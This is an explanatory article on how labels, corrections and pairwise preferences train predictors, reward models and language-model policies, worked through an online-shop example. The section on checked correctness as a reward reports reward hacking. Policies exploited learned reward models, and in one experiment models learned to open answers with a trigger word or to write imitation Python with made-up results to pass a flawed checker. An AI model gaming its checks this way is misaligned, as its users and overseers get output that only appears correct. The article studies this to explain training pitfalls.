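# Corrections and Preferences as Training Signals

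## Predictors, reward models and the judgments that train them

A machine-learning system improves at a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit data. Much of that data consists of people's judgments. A supervisor can give the right answer for an input, called a label, which may be a class such as "spam", a number, or a corrected version of the system's output. Or she can say which of two outputs is better, which is called a comparison, preference or pairwise judgment. Labels have long been the usual data for systems that classify and forecast. Comparisons became the usual data for teaching chatbots what a good reply looks like, largely on the argument that people find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to score one. Testing that argument requires careful attention to what each judgment contains, because comparisons and scores differ in more than one way.

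### One shop, three models

For example, an online shop might use a language model to draft replies to customers. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle. The shop's limit is 30 days. The model drafts two replies. Reply A is one curt sentence with the right figure. Reply B thanks her for the order, explains how to print a return label, and gives the limit as 60 days. The supervisor in this example is the person on the support desk who checks the drafts before they go out.

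The policy is the model that writes the drafts. Given the customer's message $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$, and it writes a draft by sampling from those probabilities. A second model, the predictor, takes the message, the draft and the shop's rules, and outputs the probability that the draft contains a factual error. The reward model takes a message and a draft, and outputs a single number for how good the draft is.

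A predictor and a reward model can be almost identical inside. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The two differ in what that number can be checked against. The shop can check its predictor because reply B either gives the wrong limit or doesn't. Of all the drafts given a 20% chance of error, about one in five should contain one. There is no similar way to check whether reply A deserves a reward of 3.7. That number is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other replies, unless someone ties the scale to an agreed standard.

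The field calls some predictors reward models. For example, Lambert describes an "outcome reward model" as one that learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and outputs the probability that a solution is correct.

### What the supervisor can say

The supervisor can say that reply B contains an error, or she can change "60" to "30" and return the corrected text. She might rate reply A "4 out of 5". If she sees both replies, she can say that A is better than B, and perhaps by how much.

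Real projects collect several of these at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The contractors wrote example replies and ranked the system's replies. They also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about single replies, such as whether the reply made up facts or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The team dropped the question of whether a reply was "potentially harmful" because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. So even a yes-or-no label can be hard to give when the answer depends on things the supervisor cannot see.

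### Absolute or relative, ordinal or cardinal

An absolute judgment concerns one reply on its own, and a relative judgment concerns two or more. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a classification of feedback types, defines absolute feedback as a value attached to a single target and relative feedback as a relation, such as "better than" or "equal to", among several targets.

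The other distinction is between ordinal data, which give only an order, and cardinal data, which also give the size of the differences. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the test that people still use to classify scales, based on which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal, so any relabelling that keeps the order will do, and 1, 2, 3 could be 1, 2, 50. Temperature in Celsius is what Stevens called an interval scale. Multiplying every reading by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit, keeps equal differences equal. The zero in Celsius is a convention, but a ratio scale such as length has a true zero, so only multiplication is allowed. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal.

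By this test, "4 out of 5" is ordinal, because nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stevens warned that averages of such scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that researchers who average them anyway often get useful results. Suppose one policy's two replies score 3 and 3, while another's score 1 and 5. Both policies average 3. But suppose a reply that scores 1 misinforms a customer and costs the shop $10, while a 3 earns the shop $4 and a 5 earns it $5. Then the first policy earns an average of $4 per reply, and the second loses an average of $2.50.

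People confuse the distinction between absolute and relative judgments with the one between cardinal and ordinal judgments because the familiar score is absolute and looks like a quantity, while the familiar comparison is relative and gives only an order. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe relations between outputs as natural to express but less informative, and properties of one output as more informative but harder to collect. That is a fair summary of common practice, but a relative judgment can also be cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, showed labellers two replies and asked how much they would pay to move from one to the other. The answer is relative because it prices a difference, and cardinal because the price has a size. The labellers said this took them roughly 6–10%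 longer than a plain comparison.

| | Ordinal (order only) | Cardinal (size of differences too) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (one reply) | "This contains an error"; "4 out of 5" | "Sending this would cost us $10" |
| Relative (two or more replies) | "A is better than B"; "A is much better than B" | "A is worth $3 more to us than B" |

Some entries in the table are not clear-cut. "This contains an error" is strictly a class, and it becomes an order only once everyone agrees that a reply without errors ranks above one with them. "Much better" is not strictly a size, because nobody has defined how many "slightly betters" add up to it, but developers treat it as one. Jiang and colleagues report that Meta used such graded preferences as numbers in the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, requiring a larger difference in reward where the labeller saw a larger difference in quality.

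Measuring preferences in money also requires assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum collected stated prices rather than actual payments, and their theory assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller as the last. They also propose dividing each labeller's prices by the spread of that person's answers, since one person may say $3 where another says $1 for an improvement they value equally. They object to rating scales because a 1 is not one-fifth as good as a 5. Training doesn't need such ratios, because trading off two improvements requires only comparable differences, not a true zero. Five-point scores don't meet this weaker requirement either, so the objection still holds.

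The cells also differ in what they leave undetermined. If A is worth $3 more than B, their rewards could be 5 and 2, or −1 and −4. A shop with a complete set of such prices for this customer's question would know which draft to prefer and by how much, but not whether either draft is fit to send. A supervisor who marks each draft "fit" or "unfit" provides that information, but the marks don't show how far apart two fit drafts are.

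### Why a corrected text fits no single cell

Published classifications differ on what kind of feedback the supervisor gives when she changes "60" to "30" in reply B. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* lists corrections as relative, because they respond to an output the person has seen, and demonstrations, which a person writes from scratch, as absolute. Jiang and colleagues treat an edit as a special case of a pairwise comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction as a pair, the original behaviour $\xi$ and a change $\Delta\xi$, which together give the corrected behaviour $\xi + \Delta\xi$.

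The pair is the most helpful of these descriptions because it shows where the disagreement comes from. The row of the table depends on whether the shop keeps the original. If it does, it has a comparison in which the corrected reply beats B. Otherwise it has only a reply that someone could have written from scratch, which is an absolute target for the policy to imitate.

The columns fit no better, because "ordinal" and "cardinal" describe values and a corrected text is not a value. Turning it into one requires an assumption. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* assigns all feedback that instructs instead of evaluating the top value of 1, or something lower if there is reason for doubt. The doubt is often warranted. If a busy supervisor corrects the figure from 60 to 30 but leaves a clumsy sentence alone, we can't conclude that the result is the best reply the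 shop could send.

### From a judgment to a change in the model

Training turns any judgment from the supervisor into a loss, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the judgment and small when it agrees. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples.

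Models of this kind produce raw numbers that can be anything from very negative to very positive, and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function converts one into the other:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into about 0.88 and −2 into about 0.12. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the supervisor's judgment. If the predictor gives reply B a 12% chance of containing an error and the supervisor says it does, the loss is $-\ln 0.12$, or about 2.1. If the predictor had given 88%, the loss would have been about 0.13.

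The Bradley-Terry model applies the same function to the difference between two rewards, $r_A - r_B$, and treats the result as the probability that the supervisor prefers A. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 103 and 101. A loss that depends only on the difference between two outputs is called pairwise, while a pointwise loss compares each output with its own target.

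The policy can learn from supplied texts in a similar way. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls as the policy gives higher probability to a target reply. Reinforcement learning works without a target. The policy writes a reply, the reply gets a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded replies more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast in terms of limits: a system that only imitates depends on how many demonstrations people can supply and how good they are, while one that learns by trial and error can end up better than its teachers. It can also end up very good at pleasing a faulty reward model. For that reason the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point:

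$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting policy}$$

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. He also notes that in the standard setup for language models, one reward covers the whole reply, however long it is. A low reward for reply B therefore doesn't identify the "60" as the reason.

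### The usual order of training

InstructGPT put these pieces in the order that became standard. Researchers had already used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a much broader range of tasks, mostly requests that customers had sent to earlier versions of InstructGPT.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote most of these prompts, along with the replies. The team then trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed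 this. Since adding a constant to every reward leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, the team then shifted the scale so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using scores from the reward model and no human judgments.

The 1-to-7 scores and the yes-or-no flags served to evaluate the finished models. The reward model learned from rankings alone.

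Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues worried that the model had merely fitted the tastes of the labellers who trained it, so they hired a separate group who had produced no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, two training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

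*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) places large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards that come from checking answers, at the centre of the 2025 recipes. It finds that many developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge them into one. Where no answer key exists, developers increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge, a language model standing in for a person, assesses each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all Chinese models. Checked answers and verdicts on single criteria are both absolute labels, so developers are again using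 judgments of single replies for some of what comparisons did in 2022. People also supply fewer of those judgments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model was trained to act as its own judge and that a minimal set of human annotations was enough.

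## Absolute labels and how they update a predictor

An absolute label is a claim about one item that is right or wrong regardless of any other item. For example, a supervisor can check the label "Reply B contains a factual error" using only the shop's rules.

A medical diagnosis is also an absolute label, though someone has to decide where the categories begin. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) studied models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The labels came from histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, so each tumour's label didn't depend on any other patient. The study counted borderline tumours as malignant, so a label is right or wrong only given that convention.

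The forecast "This customer will send the kettle back" turns out right or wrong once the return window closes, but neither outcome would refute "There is a 70% chance that she will send it back." The label is whether she returns the kettle, and the 70% is the predictor's output. The shop can check such outputs only by comparing them with what many customers do.

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the results. "This program passed its tests" and "this program is correct" are both absolute labels, but the first doesn't establish the second. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer set also rejected correct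 programs. Software that checks mathematical answers tends to reject correct answers too, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

"This essay deserves a 4" is an absolute label if an exam board has defined what earns a 4, because a marker can then give the wrong mark. Without such a standard, the 4 only records one reader's reaction, and readers use scales differently. The training procedure treats both kinds of 4 as the same number.

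### From a label to an update

Let $z$ be the raw number, or logit, behind the predictor's probability $p = \sigma(z)$, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the reply contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Cross-entropy is the negative-logarithm loss introduced earlier, written to cover both cases:

$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Suppose the predictor gives a reply a 0.30 chance of containing an error, and the supervisor finds one. The second term vanishes, and the loss is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.204$. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit follows from the chain rule:

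$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \frac{dL}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p) = p - y$$

Here the gradient is $0.30 - 1 = -0.70$, which is negative, so training raises the logit. A step of the full 0.70 would take the logit from −0.85 to −0.15 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.46. Real steps are much smaller and change the parameters that produce the logit. For a single unit with input $x$, *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) derives a gradient of $x(p-y)$ on the weight, so for a given input the correction is proportional to the error.

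Squared error is the usual loss for numerical labels. If the predictor estimates that a customer will need 5 minutes of staff time and she needs 8, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(5-8)^2$ is 4.5 and the gradient is $5 - 8 = -3$. The gradient is again the prediction minus the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

The parallel no longer holds when developers apply squared error to a probability. The slope of $(p-y)^2$ with respect to the logit is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, where the factor $p(1-p)$ does not cancel. In the example above, the gradient shrinks from −0.70 to −0.29. If the predictor had been confidently wrong, with $p = 0.01$, cross-entropy would give −0.99 and squared error only −0.02. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds the same extra factor with many classes and shows that it slows learning substantially.

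A predictor trained with cross-entropy learns fast from its own mistakes, but it also learns fast from the supervisor's. Suppose the predictor is rightly 99% sure of an error and the supervisor clicks "no error" by accident. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and it would grow without limit as the predictor became surer, whereas the squared error of a probability never exceeds 1.

### Why these losses favour calibrated probabilities

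Suppose ten labellers read the same reply, and seven say that it contains an error. The average cross-entropy is

$$-\big[\,0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

and its slope with respect to the logit is $p - 0.7$, which is zero only at $p = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.611. It would be 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.765 at $p = 0.9$. At 0.7, the seven "yes" labels each contribute a gradient of −0.3 and the three "no" labels each contribute +0.7, so the two groups cancel exactly.

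The arithmetic is the same for ten different replies that the predictor can't tell apart, seven of which contain errors. That is why cross-entropy leads to calibration, the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the logarithmic score and the Brier score (squared error on a probability) as the most popular examples. The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is a plausible alternative, but it isn't strictly proper. It averages $0.7 - 0.4p$ over the ten labels, so the best forecast would be a false certainty of 1. Counting wrong verdicts isn't strictly proper either, since 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes".

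The meaning of the 0.7 depends on where the labels came from. If ten labellers judged one reply, it is the share who said the reply contains an error. Those seven could be mistaken, because whether the reply contains an error is a matter of fact.

If 10% of replies contain errors, a predictor that outputs 10% for every reply is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the supervisor find the errors. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) describes this problem for medical predictions and notes that strictly proper losses avoid it. Under cross-entropy, which is one such loss, the constant forecast averages 0.325, and any predictor that correctly separates riskier replies from safer ones can score lower.

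### Supervised fine-tuning as many small labels

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the loss for a target text of $T$ tokens, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets it out, is

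$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the target text so far. Each term is a cross-entropy loss, with the next token of the target as the label and the whole vocabulary as the classes. The gradient on the logits, which *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) also gives, is the policy's probability minus 1 for the target token, and simply the policy's probability for every other token.

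Suppose the target is "You have 30 days". After "You have", the policy gives "60" a probability of 0.50, "30" a probability of 0.30 and "14" a probability of 0.20. The loss on this token is 1.204, and the gradients with respect to the three logits are +0.50, −0.70 and +0.20. Training raises the logit of "30" by the same amount as in the predictor example above and lowers the other two.

A reply of 40 tokens therefore supplies 40 absolute labels, which together imply more than the supervisor meant. She approved the reply as a whole and didn't claim that "You" was the only right way to begin it, yet the update treats "The" as a mistake. Training on many examples corrects this, because if half the targets begin with "You" and half with "The", the loss is lowest when the policy gives each about 50%. More examples don't correct the weighting, however. "30" is the token that matters to the customer,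 but it contributes only one of the 40 terms in the loss, the same as a comma.

Before fine-tuning, language models train with this loss on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so we might expect their answers to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

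### Training only on the mistakes

Correcting the mistakes of the shop's predictor seems like the easiest way to get new labels. Suppose the predictor has checked 1,000 replies, 100 of which contain errors. It flagged 120 replies, and 80 of those had errors.

| | Contains an error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

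The predictor raised 40 false alarms and missed 20 errors. If the supervisor corrects those 60 predictions and the shop trains on them alone, 20 of the 60 training examples (33%) contain an error, compared with a real rate of 10%.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured what a distorted rate does. About 19% of the tumours in their training data were malignant, and they used three standard techniques to raise the share to half. The resulting models were no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones, and they strongly overestimated the risk. Simple arithmetic predicts the size of the effect, because going from 19% to 50% adds 1.44 to the logit. The measured overestimates ranged from 1.32 to 1.50. For the shop, going from 10% to 33% adds 1.50, so a reply with a 30% chance of error would get a prediction of about 66%.

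Subtracting 1.50 from every logit would correct only the wrong rate. The 20 errors in the corrected data are also atypical, because they are exactly the ones the predictor missed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found a similar limit. A formula that corrects the probabilities after developers discard common cases at random did not work after they added synthetic rare cases, because the synthetic cases also changed what the rare class looked like. Readjusting the probabilities on separate data cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021.

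The labels cause more trouble than the rate. All 60 contradict the predictor's output, so the rule "reverse the old verdict" fits all of them and gets the other 940 replies wrong. Training is unlikely to arrive at exactly that rule, but it pushes in that direction. The 40 false alarms probably resemble the 80 correct flags, so lowering the predictor's logits on the false alarms will also lower them on the correct flags. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) reports this kind of transfer in language models, where fixing one error shifted the logits of earlier examples in proportion.

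In *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a question-answering model 100 rounds of new questions and, after each round, trained it only on the ones it had got wrong. Right after this training, the model answered about 97% of those questions correctly, but over the 100 rounds its accuracy on its original data fell from 80.3% to 66.2%. Part of that fall probably came from adapting to different datasets, which supplied most of the new questions. Accuracy on unseen questions of the new kinds rose from 31% to 49%. When they also included original examples and earlier corrections in every round of training, accuracy on the original data stayed between about 78% and 81%.

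The shop should keep the 940 confirmed predictions along with the 60 corrections. A confirmed prediction usually produces a small gradient because the predictor was already close, but together the 940 small gradients limit how far the 60 large gradients from the corrections move the predictor.

A confirmation counts only if someone checked the prediction. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) warns that annotators who accept a model's wrong suggestions can reinforce its biases when the model then trains on their answers. Predictions that nobody looked at don't count as confirmed either. If the supervisor opens only the 120 flagged replies, she finds 80 errors and never learns about the other 20 errors, so the predictor appears to catch every error. Prostate cancer screening has the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification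 bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, which leaves little information about cancer in the rest.

The supervisor could check a random tenth of the unflagged replies, which would contain about two errors, and give each resulting label ten times the weight. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) develops corrections for the related case where developers choose which items are worth labelling. It also finds that the uncorrected bias sometimes helps neural networks by making them less prone to overfit. But a sample made up entirely of the predictor's mistakes is skewed in an especially unhelpful way.

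### Labels on the situations the learner reaches

Keeping the confirmed predictions isn't enough when a model's outputs determine its next inputs. A model that learned to steer from a good driver has examples only from the middle of the road. If it drifts to the edge, it has no labels for what to do there, so it is likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and that mistake can lead to errors on all the steps that follow. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes,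 compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a policy to imitate the expert's driving. The policy then drives, the expert labels each situation it reached with what she would have done, and the policy trains again on all the labels collected so far. Repeating this cycle gradually fills the data with the situations the policy gets into. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as deciding, for each situation, whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been. The data include her agreements as well as her corrections, which avoids the selection problem above.

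The bound becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When recovery is easy, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. When one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

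Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track floating in space. Extra laps by the human expert didn't help a policy that only imitated her, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy that only imitated the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of standing right next to one.

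Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the $T^2$ bound made plain imitation look worse than it has to be. They prove that imitation with the logarithmic loss can also achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one set of parameters for every step. Under those conditions, asking the expert for more labels brings no general improvement. The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The racing policy probably couldn't reproduce a human driver, because it was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, so the proof and the racing result don't conflict. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive labelling to help in practice.

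A language model faces the same difficulty. In fine-tuning, each token label follows the supervisor's text, but in use each token follows the model's own text. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to models that fix software bugs over many steps, with a larger model as the expert. Their two models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative. That alternative also trained on situations the learner had reached, so such training can't explain the gain alone. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the expert taking over some turns, which keeps early attempts from failing before they yield anything useful.

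### Random noise and shared bias

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether supervisors' mistakes have a pattern. Suppose supervisors click the wrong button at random 10% of the time. The predictor then settles at a 0.9 probability of an error for replies that contain one, and 0.1 for clean replies. With 100 labels on similar replies that contain an error, the share labelled correctly typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 labels. More data reduces this random variation, and the predictor still ranks the replies correctly. However, its probabilities stay too close to 0.5, with a true chance of $p$ predicted as $0.1 + 0.8p$, until someone estimates the rate of wrong clicks and corrects for it.

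Now suppose that all the supervisors learned the rules from an old handbook with a 60-day limit, so they all mark reply B as correct. The predictor learns that 60 days is right, and more labels from these supervisors would not correct it. A test on fresh labels from them would show excellent accuracy and calibration. Only labels from another source, such as the current rules, would expose the mistake.

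### Checked correctness as a reward

When a program checks a policy's answers, its verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, can serve directly as the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers. Software compared mathematical answers with a key and ran programs against test cases, and a smaller set of rules rewarded the right format. Each answer's reward $r_i$ then became an advantage, its distance from the group's average:

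$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are equal, the correct ones get +1.73 each and the others −0.58. The update multiplies the token gradients from supervised fine-tuning by these numbers, so it raises the probability of every token in a correct answer and lowers that of every token in a wrong one. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model whose reinforcement learning used such checks for every prompt and no reward model.

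The difference between random and patterned mistakes matters even more here, because the policy can learn to exploit the patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training tolerates moderate noise, but it redrew the noise each time a question came up and acknowledges that this does not model a checker's persistent blind spots. Real test suites have such blind spots, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) treats them as persistent errors on particular tasks.

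Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built blind spots into a checker. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, and the checker was accurate except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, still did mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with an accurate checker. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict these failures. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format did far less harm, because the model learned to avoid that format.

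Patterned errors don't always do so much damage. In Zhang's study of real unit tests, programs that the tests wrongly accepted raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The damage depends largely on whether the policy can find what triggers the error and produce it often enough for training to reinforce it.

Even with a perfect checker, the policy learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because every reward equals the average. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that counted how many of the required proof steps an attempt completed. For writing new code, the graded reward led to 93.5% success and the pass-or-fail reward to 71.0%. For repairing existing proofs, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

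A pass-or-fail reward also makes guessing free, since a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the policy state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtracts the squared error from the reward:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.49. A policy that claimed certainty would average only 0.40.

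## Pairwise judgments and how they train a reward model

A checker can only separate right answers from wrong ones. It gives two drafts the same mark if both state the 30-day limit, even if the supervisor strongly prefers sending one of them. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out that a single comparison like hers has no objective test of correctness. Researchers can only count how often people make the same choice. The theory he built on such counts in the 1920s is a precursor of the one used to train reward models.

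### Quality perceived with noise

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions will not always choose the same one. So he treated the quality that a person perceives in a sample as something that fluctuates, and he laid out his scale so that the perceptions form a bell curve around a typical value, $S$. On each occasion, the person prefers whichever sample seems better at that moment. If the typical values are close together, the fluctuations often reverse the order, and if they are far apart, they rarely do. The share of judgments in favour of one sample therefore measures the distance between the two:

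$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments that prefer sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50%, about 0.61 for 73%), and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two perceptions. The correlation $\rho$ is positive if, for example, a generous mood makes both samples look better, and negative if a good sample makes the other look worse.

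The full equation has more unknowns than the data can determine, so Thurstone offered simpler versions. The simplest assumes that the perceptions are uncorrelated and equally noisy, which leaves $S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma x_{12}$. Assuming equal noise is risky. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example in which judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although one quality gap is only two-thirds the size of the other. The win rates match because the judges' perceptions are noisier where the gap is larger.

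Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural unit of measurement and tasters tire if they have to assess many samples at once. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model for chess players in the 1920s. It gives each item a positive strength $s$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $s = e^r$ gives the form that reward models use:

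$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The last step divides the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$.

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model differ only in the shape of the noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give one interpretation of this difference in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If a person's impression of an item is the average of many small sensations, the noise follows a bell curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those sensations, the noise typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. In practice the fitted models are usually very similar.

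Suppose the shop adds a reply C, which politely refers the customer to the returns page without answering her question. When many supervisors compare A with B and B with C, the first reply in each pair wins 73% of the time. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, each of these gaps in reward is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Odds give the same result because they multiply under this model. A 73% chance is odds of 2.7 to 1, and $2.7 \times 2.7$ gives 7.3 to 1, or 88%. The simplest version of Thurstone's model predicts 89%. The shop can test the prediction by asking supervisors to compare A and C. If A wins only 60% of the time, no set of three rewards will fit all three results.

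### From a comparison to an update

The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the supervisor's choice. If $r_w$ is the reward of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser,

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The slope of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, so if $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-p$$

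Training raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the loser being preferred.

| The model before the update | $r_w - r_l$ | Probability given to the judgment | Loss | Size of the push on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
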